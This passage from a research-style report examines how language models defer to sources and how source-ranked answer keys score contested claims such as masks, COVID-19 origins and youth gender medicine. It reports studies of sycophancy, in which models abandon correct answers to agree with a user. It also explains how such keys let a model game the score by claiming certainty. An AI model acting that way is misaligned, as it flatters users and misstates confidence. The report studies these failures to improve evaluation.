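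- In OLMo-3.1-32B, the separation was incomplete. Removing the source pattern lowered agreement with users by 37 points, about as much as removing the user pattern did.

A model that has learned not to flatter its users may therefore still defer too much to sources, so evaluators need to test for the two problems separately. Removing the source pattern isn't yet a remedy, because Kumar and Chopra didn't check whether the altered models could still benefit from a correct source.

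The term "authority bias" can cause confusion. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, use it for almost the opposite behaviour, in which a model trusts its user over a database. They found this in six older models, including ChatGPT-3.5.

### Rank, or any endorsement at all?

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that the prestige of a cited journal had almost no effect on how often language models made factual errors. They built 220,564 prompts from true and false claims about law, medicine, science and general knowledge, and attached a real or invented citation to each claim. Another model then judged whether the responses of seven models were factually wrong. Averaged over true and false claims, adding a citation raised every model's error rate. But when invented articles were attributed to journals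 at four levels of prestige, from leading to obscure, error rates differed by at most 3.7 points, in no consistent order.

Simple deference can't explain most of these errors. Error rates rose most when an invented citation supported a true claim. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate on true claims rose from 18% without a citation to 37% with an invented one, whereas a model that deferred to the citation would have accepted the claims and made fewer errors. On false claims, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B made fewer errors when Khurana and colleagues added an invented citation. Apparently, the citations made these three models more likely to reject a claim, whether it was true or false. Distrust of the citations may have been reasonable, since half of them came from a field unrelated to the claim, but it led the models to reject true claims. Only Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models accepted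 false claims more often with a citation, by up to 4.6 points.

Rank affected Mammen and colleagues' models much more than Khurana and colleagues', probably in part because Mammen and colleagues stated the rank in plain words, while Khurana and colleagues' models had to infer it from a journal's title. Another likely reason is that Khurana and colleagues showed one citation at a time, and names can have a large effect when sources compete. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among news stories about 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed the models' choices, and instructing them not to favour any outlet failed to override these preferences.

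Some of language models' apparent deference to authority is a response to seeing any answer mentioned. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured this with a neutral sentence such as "One of the listed options is B". In small open models, the neutral sentence produced between half and all of the shift caused by a professor's endorsement of B. Experiments without such a control will overstate the effect of authority. The differences between ranks in Mammen and colleagues' results are more reliable, because every endorser named an answer in the same words.

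Models can also be swayed by statistics that only look like evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that giving a source impossible statistics raised its credibility with models about 74% as much as giving it valid ones. When a model's written reasoning questioned the impossible numbers, the model typically endorsed the source anyway. We can identify this bias without estimating how reliable the source is, because the impossible numbers are themselves a reason to distrust it.

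All these experiments are simpler than the situations in which people use AI. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts, so the models had no prior knowledge to check them against. Several experiments force a choice among fixed options, with no chance to reason first or look anything up. Mammen and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. In most experiments, the endorsers give no reasons. A real physician would explain the diagnosis, which would help a model catch a bad argument but might also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

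### Does scoring against a source ranking cause deference?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training models against a ranked list of sources makes them defer more. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) uses credibility ratings of news outlets to check claims. It warns that biases in the ratings may influence a model in training and evaluation, but doesn't measure whether they do.

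An evaluation can affect how much models defer only if developers train on its scores or use them to decide which version to release. Even then, the effect depends largely on whether the model can see where claims come from. If a test asks for facts from memory, training on its answer key teaches the model the top source's answers, including the mistakes, but gives it no practice in deferring. If the model searches the web and sees who published each page, an answer key that never counts the top source as wrong rewards the model for siding with that source every time.

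Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closest to testing this. They used random strings of letters as labels for two invented sources, and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two rounds:

1. In the first round, the model saw statements from both sources, along with questions and answers on the same subjects. Statements with one label always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.
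2. In the second round, it saw new statements with both labels but no answers to check them against. It absorbed more from the source that had been reliable.

The researchers then made the better source mostly, rather than always, reliable. The model learned that source's false statements better than the worse source's true ones, even though the answers in its training contradicted those false statements. Training can therefore teach a model to rely on a label more than the evidence in a particular case supports. The differences were small, however, and in one test the model learned statements with an unfamiliar label better than those with the reliable one.

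Rewards can also teach a model to accept claims in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to make models believe false statements in their prompts. The trained models also believed 74% to 100% of false claims from other datasets. However, that training aimed to produce belief, whereas a source-ranked answer key would encourage it only as a side effect.

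Other evidence suggests that models learn much of their deference from ordinary text, which already contains plenty of respect for professors. Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. The earliest versions, known as base models, have only learned to predict text, without an answer key. They already gave a professor's claim more weight than that of a stranger who is usually wrong. Of 200 comparisons between endorsements, 196 went in the same direction in the base models as in the finished models trained from them.

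Later training strengthened this tendency in some models. In three of the five model families that Yao and colleagues studied, the gaps between endorsements grew several-fold. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly found that the components that carry a stated opinion in Llama-3.1-8B already existed in the base model. Later training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest components in one group. Neither study links the increase to any ranking of sources.

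Training can also make models defer too much even without a fixed ranking of sources. Yao and colleagues had models answer questions, then had the user reply, "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option. Finished models switched to that option on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. OLMo-2 changed all of its most firmly held answers. A user's unsupported opinion can't be better evidence than all of those answers, so this is clearly bias. Many researchers suspect that training on human approval teaches models to agree with users, although Yao and colleagues couldn't identify which part of training was responsible.

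If models had already absorbed a strict ranking, they should also ignore poor sources when a better one is available, but they often don't. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable and one unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. With Reuters as the reliable source, an unknown source still influenced 24% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that labels can fail during training too, since training models on documents marked as false could still increase their belief in the contents.

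Most likely, models pick up a rough respect for institutions from ordinary text, and later training sometimes amplifies it. A reward based on a ranking of sources could plausibly amplify it further when the sources are visible, but the existing evidence doesn't show by how much.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer the causal question with a fairly small experiment. They would start with three copies of the same open model and train them on the same invented questions. Each question would come with reports from one agency, which is right 90% of the time, and five independent journals, each right 70% of the time. Only the rewards and the labels would differ:

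- The first copy earns a reward for matching the agency.
- The second earns a reward for matching the truth, which the researchers know because they invented it.
- The third also earns a reward for matching the truth, but sees the reports without the names of their sources.

The answer keys for the first two copies would differ on about 10% of questions. After training, the researchers would test all three copies on new subjects with a new agency. The most revealing questions would be those where all five journals contradict the agency. The agency then has only a 12% chance of being right, as in the pipe-coating example, so a model that weighs evidence well should side with the journals.

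The test should also include real facts the models know. Researchers would first record how sure each copy was of its answer, as Yao and colleagues did, and then add endorsements from sources described as more or less reliable, as Ravikiran and Vohra did. Some endorsements should be correct, so a copy can't do well by ignoring every source.

If the first copy sided with the new agency much more often than the second, even against strong evidence, training it to match the ranking would have caused the difference. If the two behaved alike, any deference would have to have another cause. Comparing the second copy with the third would show how much a model gains from knowing who made each claim. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with real publishers, using trusted source alignment as the reward, to test whether the result holds outside an invented world.

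## What does a strict ranking do with contested claims?

The experiments on deference all compared models against a correct answer. For a contested claim, nobody has that answer yet, because competent, informed sources still disagree when the evaluators write the test. The strict priority rule usually produces a verdict anyway, since it depends only on which source ranks highest. In current disputes over masks, the origin of COVID-19 and the treatment of gender dysphoria in minors, the verdict changes depending on which body ranks first. Scoring models against that verdict also rewards them for sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

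### Why sources disagree

Sources disagree for at least four reasons. An invented cough syrup can illustrate all of them.

| Reason | Example | What strict priority returns |
|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | Three small trials of the syrup give different results | The top source's answer, without its doubts |
| Equally ranked bodies differ | One country's drug agency finds that the syrup works and another's finds that it doesn't | Nothing, until someone puts one agency first |
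| Sources understand the question differently | One agency takes "works" to mean a shorter cough, the other to mean better sleep | The top source's answer to its own question |
| Sources have different values | Both agree that the syrup helps a little and causes drowsiness, but not on whether children should take it | The top source's preference, recorded as a fact |

Thin evidence also causes a problem when the top source rates the answer to a question as unclear. If graders count "unclear" as an answer, it goes into the key, and a model that answers yes or no loses the point. If they don't, the question passes to the next source on the list, which the evaluators trust less and which may have an answer only because it was less careful. Under the second rule, the more cautious the top source is, the more of the key comes from sources ranked below it.

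Better evidence can eventually settle whether a syrup shortens a cough, but not how much drowsiness is worth accepting for a quieter night. An institution's rank gives it no special knowledge of how to make that tradeoff. Most real disputes involve both kinds of question.

### Masks

Cochrane is an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health research, and most evidence hierarchies would place its work at or near the top. In January 2023 it updated *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, a review of randomised trials by Tom Jefferson and colleagues. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, counted 78 trials in the review, six of them from the COVID-19 pandemic.

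Nine of the trials tested masks in the community against flu-like or COVID-like illness. Their combined risk ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09), meaning 5% less illness in the groups that received masks or advice to wear them. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that masks probably make little or no difference. Many commentators shortened this to "masks don't work".

Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate and misleading. In Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023), she explained that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and the results were inconclusive. The trials couldn't show whether wearing a mask protects people, partly because so many participants didn't wear one. In the trial given the most weight, 42.3% of people encouraged to wear masks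 did so, compared with 13.3% of the others.

A gap that small can hide a useful effect. Suppose a mask cuts the wearer's own risk by 30% and protects nobody else. Taking the risk without masks as 1, the average risk would be

- 1 − 0.423 × 0.3 = 0.873 in the group with encouragement, and
- 1 − 0.133 × 0.3 = 0.960 in the other group.

The trial would find a reduction of only 9%, well within the review's confidence interval. A nurse deciding whether to wear a mask would want to know about the 30%.

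Critics in The Conversation argued that the review should not have relied on randomised trials alone, and should also have considered how the virus spreads and how masks filter air. A blog hosted by the scientific publisher PLOS argued that scientists agree about masks more than the public dispute suggests. In *The Cochrane Editors' comments*, published by Trust the Evidence, Jefferson instead accused the editors of trying to discredit the review's authors.

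Soares-Weiser had planned to have the abstract and the plain-language summary reworded, but Cochrane dropped the plan in June 2024 after talking to the authors. Jefferson and his co-writer Carl Heneghan wrote about the reversal in *Cochrane U-turn on masks*, published on Trust the Evidence. The abstract, the summary and the editor's statement therefore all remain online, and a reader could take a different answer from each.

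Suppose a test ranks Cochrane first and asks, "Do masks reduce the spread of respiratory viruses?" A grader who reads the abstract will probably write no. A grader who reads the summary, which begins "We are uncertain", will write unclear. One who reads the editor's statement will decide that Cochrane hasn't answered the question, move on to a health agency that recommends masks, and write yes. All three have followed the rule, so the fixed list hasn't even produced agreement between graders, one of its main attractions.

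### The origin of COVID-19

The virus that causes COVID-19 may have reached people from an infected animal, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or through an accident in coronavirus research in the same city. The US intelligence agencies have never agreed on which is more likely. In 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought an infected animal more likely, while the FBI and the Energy Department thought a laboratory accident more likely, according to a declassified report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies (ODNI, 2023). The CIA and one other agency couldn't decide. All of them considered both explanations plausible.

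In January 2025 the CIA concluded, with "low confidence", that COVID most likely came from a laboratory. Klepper (2025), in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported that the change came from a fresh analysis rather than new intelligence, and that the Energy Department's confidence had also been low. According to a Common Dreams opinion piece that argues for a laboratory origin, the FBI holds that view with moderate confidence and Germany's foreign intelligence service also favours it.

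Scientists who study the question lean the other way. A panel of 27 experts convened by the World Health Organization spent more than three years on it and concluded that the weight of the evidence suggests an animal origin (WHO, 2025). But China had not handed over early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan, or information about safety at the city's laboratories. In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the panel's members write that nobody can be certain without more data.

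*Animal spillover?* (Michigan Public, July 2026) found that virologists were much less divided than the intelligence agencies about the origin of COVID-19. The virologists point to 2022 studies showing that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, although nobody has found an infected animal there. An animal origin is the better-supported explanation, but the missing data leave the question open.

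Some governments treat the question of Covid-19's origin as closed. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". A June 2026 release, listed in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), describes research in Wuhan as "now widely viewed as the source" of a leak, although the same office had reported a split on the question three years earlier. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the press release went further than the documents published with it appear to show. China's government suggested in an April 2025 white paper that the virus may have emerged earlier in the United States.

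| Body at the top of the list | "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory in Wuhan?" |
|---|---|
| WHO's expert panel | Probably not, but unresolved |
| National Intelligence Council, 2023 | Probably not |
| CIA, until January 2025 | No verdict |
| CIA, since January 2025 | Probably, with low confidence |
| White House website | Yes |
| Chinese government | No |

If the answer key allows only yes or no, it must record both the CIA's guarded judgment and the White House's flat assertion as "yes". If the CIA ranked highest, the key would have changed from no verdict to "yes" in a single weekend, without any new intelligence about the virus.

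ODNI explained in 2023 that the agencies differ largely because they give different weight to intelligence reports and scientific publications. An evaluator who ranks one agency first therefore adopts that agency's weighting, probably without knowing what it is.

The wording of the question matters too. ODNI's definition of a "laboratory-associated incident" includes accidents during sample collection. If a researcher had caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples in a cave, the agencies would count that as laboratory-associated, but many people would not call it a lab leak.

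### Gender dysphoria in minors

Gender dysphoria is distress people feel because their gender identity doesn't match their sex. Some minors with this diagnosis take puberty blockers, which pause puberty, or hormones that give the body some traits of the other sex. Surgery is much rarer. Axios' *Plastic surgeons urge against surgeries for trans youths* (2026) cites an estimate that about 3,700 American patients aged 12 to 18 had surgery from 2016 to 2019.

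In England, a 2024 review led by the paediatrician Hilary Cass for the National Health Service found that the evidence for puberty blockers and hormones in young people with gender dysphoria was weak, and the service stopped prescribing blockers routinely. A 2025 guideline from medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland allows both treatments in individual cases after careful assessment.

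American institutions contradict one another. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services published its own review, which sharply criticized medical treatment. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which had reaffirmed its support for such care in 2023, rejected the review the same day. The academy's president, Kressly, objected that the review relied on a narrow set of data and misrepresented the medical consensus.

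The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Position Statement on Gender Surgery for Children and Adolescents* (2026) found too little evidence that the benefits of hormonal and surgical treatment outweigh the risks, and advised surgeons to wait until a patient is at least 19. The American Medical Association agreed that surgery should generally wait for adulthood. It also told reporters that it supports "evidence-based treatment, including gender-affirming care", according to the Washington Examiner's *AMA flip-flops on gender surgeries for minors*. The association's two statements could both be true, but a grader who found only one might put the association on either side of the dispute, depending on which statement it was.

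| Body at the top of the list | "Is medical treatment appropriate for some minors with gender dysphoria?" |
|---|---|
| HHS | No |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | Yes |
| American Society of Plastic Surgeons | Not enough evidence of net benefit; no surgery before 19 |
| English health service | No routine use of puberty blockers |
| German, Austrian and Swiss societies | Yes, in individual cases |

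Counting these bodies as separate votes would not be reliable either. The plastic surgeons did no systematic review of their own and relied partly on the Cass and HHS reviews. HHS (2026) then praised the surgeons for their statement. An evaluator who treated HHS and the surgeons as independent would count some of the same evidence twice.

Political pressure makes the later statements harder to interpret. The American Academy of Pediatrics has asked the Federal Trade Commission to withdraw a legal demand for information about its position, arguing that the demand violates the First Amendment. In October 2026, HHS sent a "final demand" to six major medical organisations that support these treatments (Etzel, 2026, *HHS issues 'final demand' to medical groups on gender transitions for minors*). If one of them now changes its position, outsiders will struggle to tell whether evidence or pressure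 changed it. The plastic surgeons told their members in August 2024, before this pressure, that the evidence was of low certainty.

Much of the disagreement is about which risks are worse, not what the studies found. "Low certainty" means that researchers can't tell with much confidence how much a treatment helps or harms, not that the treatment fails. The plastic surgeons acknowledge that many of their specialty's other recommendations also rest on weak evidence. They want a higher standard here because the effects are irreversible, the patients are young, and nobody can reliably predict whose distress will last. Supporters of treatment worry more about leaving adolescents in distress while puberty changes their bodies.

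A test could specify a country, as the prompts in FactCheckQA did. That works for asking whether a doctor may prescribe puberty blockers, because the law differs between countries, but not for asking whether the drugs relieve distress. Nobody thinks the drugs' effects depend on the country, but an answer key that follows each country's health authority might mark the same answer false in London and true in Berlin.

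### How the score rewards overconfidence

Suppose the evidence makes a claim 60% likely, and the top source's verdict is "true". One model gives the claim a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 1.0. Evaluators can grade both with the squared penalty described earlier, known as the Brier score, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

| Stated probability | Penalty against the key | Expected penalty against the world |
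|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 |
| 1.0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |

Scoring against the key ranks the two models in the wrong order. Over 100 such claims, the overconfident model would receive no penalty points and the calibrated one would receive 16. If evaluators could later learn the truth about all 100 claims and score against that, the expected penalties would be 40 points for the overconfident model and 24 for the calibrated one.

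The same holds for other probabilities. If a claim is true with probability *p* and a model states *q*, the expected penalty against the world is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

No answer can reduce the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a model does best by stating the probability supported by the evidence. If the answer key instead marks the claim "true", the penalty is (1 − *q*)², and a model does best by claiming certainty.

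A model can exploit this only if it can predict the source's verdict. If the top source called 60 of every 100 such claims true and 40 false, with no detectable pattern, an answer of 60% would also score best against the key. But institutions are usually more predictable. An agency that endorses whatever looks more likely than not will call almost all of these claims true, and a model trained on the key can learn to answer 100% instead of 60%.

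### Penalising only overconfident statements

Evans and colleagues suggest a different way to grade questions that evaluators don't know how to settle. Graders would count a statement as negligent only if it was overconfident, and would allow any statement that expressed enough doubt.

The proposal's example is the effect of minimum wages on employment. In 2013, the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether a federal minimum of nine dollars an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed and about a third disagreed. Under the proposal, a model would be at fault if it flatly stated that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment. It could still say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, if it added that many people read the evidence differently. It could also report what surveys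 of economists have found, which graders can easily check.

Under a strict ranking, an answer key might instead follow the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress. In 2019 the office estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, but it gave a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. An answer key that recorded only "yes, it reduces employment" would penalise a model for expressing the office's own uncertainty.

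A system can state a probability without expressing doubt. Evans and colleagues imagine one that claims to have considered all the evidence and puts the existence of God at exactly 72%. That is a very confident statement because it implies that listeners have little reason to look elsewhere. A model could likewise give an animal origin for COVID-19 a probability of 75%. The Brier score would capture only that number, but readers would also need to know that records from one Wuhan laboratory might move it close to 0 or 100%.

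The proposal gives developers a reason to make models hedge everything. Evans and colleagues worry that models might attach caveats to every statement, and that users would ignore these caveats as they ignore terms of service. They expect competition to limit this, since caveats are irritating and people will prefer systems that leave out unnecessary ones. Competition seems less likely to have this effect on a benchmark, where a developer who wants a high score loses nothing by adding caveats unless the test also rewards definite claims.

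Hedging can also mislead people about settled questions. To leave room for challenges to a mistaken consensus, Evans and colleagues suggest letting models contradict the consensus but requiring them to state it when they do. A model could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Without that requirement, a model could reply that some researchers link vaccines to autism and others don't. Both claims are true, but a parent would come away thinking that experts are split.

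Journalists call this false balance. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers had published from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Koehler (2016) tested the effect on readers in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* Although all the participants saw how many experts took each side of several economic questions, those who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling near-unanimity from real division.

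The Brier score would penalise false balance if evaluators compared answers with the truth or with sound probabilities. On a claim that is 99% likely, answering 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for answering 0.99. Both answers would pass a rule against overconfidence alone, so that rule suits only unsettled questions.

Evaluators then have to decide which questions those are. Evans and colleagues treat a question as straightforwardly settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree. Public controversy is a poor guide, because powerful groups can dispute a matter even when the evidence is clear, as with evolution. One institution's dissent doesn't make a question unsettled either. By this standard, the question of whether vaccines are linked to autism was as settled after the CDC rewrote its page as before.

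### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers' verdicts offer a rough way to tell settled claims from ambiguous ones. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, had examined. The sites gave matching ratings to about 70% of them. After the researchers adjusted for minor differences, such as the sites' rating scales, only one conflict remained.

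*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, both of which mostly rate statements by politicians. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on plain truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on claims in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false".

The two studies are compatible. Fact-checkers seldom contradict each other outright, but they often differ about how misleading a claim is, and a yes-or-no answer key can't record those differences. The main FactCheckQA test avoids the problem by leaving out every claim labeled neither true nor false, almost a third of the collection.

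Fact-checkers can agree simply because they consulted the same experts. In September 2020, PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It withdrew the article in May 2021 because scientists had begun to dispute its sources' assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus. PolitiFact was probably right to doubt the claim, since almost all US intelligence agencies had concluded by 2023 that the virus was not genetically engineered. But its rating expressed far more certainty than its evidence supported, and an answer key that copied the rating would have had the same flaw.

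## What could be used instead of a fixed ranking?

Evaluators who don't want to copy the top source's errors or overconfidence can let stated reasons override the ranking, estimate each source's reliability from data, record probabilities instead of verdicts, or hold hearings on disputed questions. They can also limit a test to questions that don't require trusting a source. These methods all take more work than looking up the highest-ranked answer. Several also fail if no source has published the truth, which matters more as AI systems become able to answer questions that their evaluators can't.

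### A ranking that reasons can override

The smallest change is to treat the ranking as a starting point. Graders begin with the top source's answer and change it only for a reason on a published list, much as GRADE lets reviewers move medical evidence up or down. A list for a general truthfulness test might include these reasons:

| Reason to override | Past case | Change to the key |
|---|---|---|
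| The source changed its position without new evidence | The CDC on vaccines and autism, 2025 | Keep the earlier answer |
| The source states more certainty than its evidence supports | WHO on airborne spread, March 2020 | Record "unsettled" |
| Sound tests that the source didn't consider contradict it | The 1992 advice on hormone therapy, once the 2002 trial appeared | Follow the tests |
| Anyone can check the claim, and the check contradicts the source | Textbooks on 3-SAT, from October 2026 | Follow the check |

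Such a list of reasons is easy to write with hindsight, and the next error may not fit any of them. Graders also have to read beyond the top source to notice that a reason applies, which uses up some of the time the ranking saved. They will agree with one another less often because they have to judge for themselves what counts as "sound tests".

A bigger danger is that graders who dislike a verdict can usually find some fault in the evidence for it. The CDC did this when it dismissed vaccine studies for being observational and then relied on weaker evidence itself. Test organisers can make this harder by having graders record the reason for each override before they see any model's answers.

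As with Lackey's exception to complete deference, overrides help only if graders are right in more than half of them. The organisers should therefore check past overrides against later evidence.

### Learning reliability from the answers

Evaluators could instead estimate how reliable each source is from the answers it gives. The difficulty is that they need to know which answers are true to judge the sources, and which sources are reliable to judge the answers. *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) introduced TruthFinder, an early algorithm for this problem. Later truth-discovery algorithms typically work as follows:

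1. Assume that every source has the same accuracy, say 80%.
2. Calculate how likely each answer is to be true, using a vote weighted by accuracy.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives a small example in which five sources list where five computer scientists work. Wrong answers are in italics.

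| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | *Berkeley* | MIT | MIT | *Microsoft* |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | *Wisconsin* | *Wisconsin* | *Wisconsin* |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | *AT&T* | *BEA* | *BEA* | *BEA* |
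| Halevy | Google | Google | *Washington* | *Washington* | *Washington* |

The example starts with only A, B and C, which worked independently, and assumes that each question has five possible wrong answers. In the first round, the three answers for Carey each have a probability of 32%. But A agrees with at least one other source about everyone else, so its estimated accuracy rises to 83%, while B's falls to 65% and C's to 47%. The algorithm has now identified A as the best source without anyone checking an answer. The probability of A's answer for Carey therefore rises to 59% in the second round and about 70% in the third.

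If the example also includes D and E, which copied from C, with E introducing an error of its own, C's wrong answers win the vote for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. After one round, the algorithm estimates C's accuracy at 98% and A's at 42%, although A is right about all five researchers and C about only two. Further rounds make this worse because C's votes count for more.

Dong and colleagues use shared mistakes to calculate how likely it is that one source copied another. Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate and, if one copies the other, it copies 80% of its entries. Each shared mistake then multiplies the odds of copying by about 20, but each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. C and D share three mistakes, while A and B share only correct answers. Once the algorithm is nearly sure that D copies C, it counts D's vote at about a fifth of its normal value.

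The algorithm has to look for copying from the first round. Otherwise a source with many copies wins the early votes, the algorithm treats its mistakes as correct answers, and the copying becomes hard to detect.

The researchers tested several versions on author lists from 877 online bookstores, covering 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers.

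| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| One vote per bookstore | 71% |
| Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Votes discounted for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and counting similar lists as partial agreement | 89% |

The ten most-copied bookstores had an average estimated accuracy of only 75%, and a vote among those ten alone got 58% of the lists right, so being widely copied was a poor sign of quality. The best method took only about three minutes to run, but versions that estimate accuracy and copying together may keep switching between answers without settling.

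*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that using shared mistakes to detect copying becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, and that chains of copying are harder to detect than direct copying. If five journals repeat an agency that is rarely wrong, the algorithm may treat them as five independent confirmations. It would then be far too confident when the agency errs.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied a more elaborate version to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web, and scored 119 million pages. The researchers inspected 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness.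 Ranking by prominence would have put many of these sites in the wrong order.

The algorithm did much better when it started from an existing authority. The average squared error of its main version fell from 0.105 to 0.054 when the researchers set the initial accuracies using Freebase, a collaboratively edited database, instead of assuming 80% for every source. But they also relied largely on Freebase to decide which facts were true, so some of the improvement may just be closer agreement with Freebase. They left copy detection on this scale unsolved.

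Truth discovery is most useful for building an answer key when many sources answer many of the same questions, as bookstores do. A health agency and a plumbing journal answer too few of the same questions for it to compare them. A manipulator could also earn a high score by publishing thousands of trivial truths, then use that score to spread an important falsehood.

### Probabilities, dates and expiry

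For contested claims, an answer key can record the probability that a claim is true instead of labeling it true or false. That probability might come from a weighted vote or a panel of experts. Graders then calculate the model's expected Brier score, assuming the recorded probability is right. A model gets the best expected score by stating that probability.

An answer key that records a single probability can be too precise. If one panel would put a claim at 60% and another at 75%, a key that records 60% penalises a model for agreeing with the second panel. Evaluators can instead record a range and penalise only answers outside it. The range has to be fairly narrow, since a key that accepts anything from 10% to 90% would rule out very few answers.

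Some questions need several acceptable answers because people understand them differently. Evans and colleagues give the example of the claim that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, which is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest by volume. They suggest scoring the claim under each interpretation and weighting each score by how likely listeners are to understand the claim that way. If 90% of listeners think of height and the rest think of volume, the claim scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

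Answer keys also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable portion of the questions in five widely used factuality benchmarks had outdated answers. A model can then lose points for giving a more current answer than the key.

Graders can record a date with each answer in the key, which shows the period the answer covers and lets them test whether models know the date too. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) includes a question about the UNESCO status of Cheoyongmu, a Korean court dance. The key gives the answer, "inscribed", and the date it became true, November 2009. One model answered correctly but gave a date two years too late, an error graders would have missed if the key had no dates.

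Graders check an answer again when it reaches its expiry date. The US poverty rate for 2020 hardly needs an expiry date, but the side effects of a new drug might need checking every year. Graders leave a question out of the score if its answer has expired and no one has checked it yet. If 1,000 answers expire each year and each takes 20 minutes to check, the work takes about 333 hours a year. Checking won't help if graders only look at the same source again, as with the CDC's page.

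### Hearings, appeals and prediction markets

Evans and colleagues suggest that complaints about an AI system's statements could be judged partly on the model of courts, which deal with disputed facts by hearing both sides and allowing appeals. The system and the people behind it could present evidence that a statement was true, and the evaluators would, at least in some cases, publish detailed reasons for their decisions.

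Many verdicts would be provisional, and evaluators would keep re-examining them even if no system repeated the statement. This matters because developers will train their systems to avoid any statement that has been penalized. If the verdict was wrong, a true statement could disappear from AI systems' answers, leaving no new case to appeal. Evans and colleagues also suggest reversing a penalty if the statement later turns out to be true.

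Full hearings are expensive, so the proposal reserves them for a few cases. Cheap software would screen any suspicious statement, and more thorough investigations would follow only where the software was unsure or someone was willing to pay. The software would predict what a full investigation would conclude, so each investigation would also test the software. In the pipe-coating example, strict priority and the weighted vote disagree on about 81 of every 1,000 questions. Ten-hour hearings on just those questions would take 810 hours.

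The two sides may not be equally strong. A developer has money and a motive to defend its model's answers, but usually nobody has the job of attacking them, so a benchmark would probably have to pay a critic. Evans and colleagues also warn of a political risk that whoever controls the hearings could use them for censorship or propaganda. They suggest that evaluators should not rely heavily on precedent, so that old mistakes don't become rules.

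Prediction markets could help evaluators decide what to re-examine. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a probability of about 12%. Evans and colleagues suggest that AI systems and evaluators could both treat one central, subsidised market as a trusted source. Evaluators would submit relevant questions and reconsider an earlier verdict if a price changed a lot. The subsidy matters because few people would otherwise trade on narrow topics such as pipe coatings.

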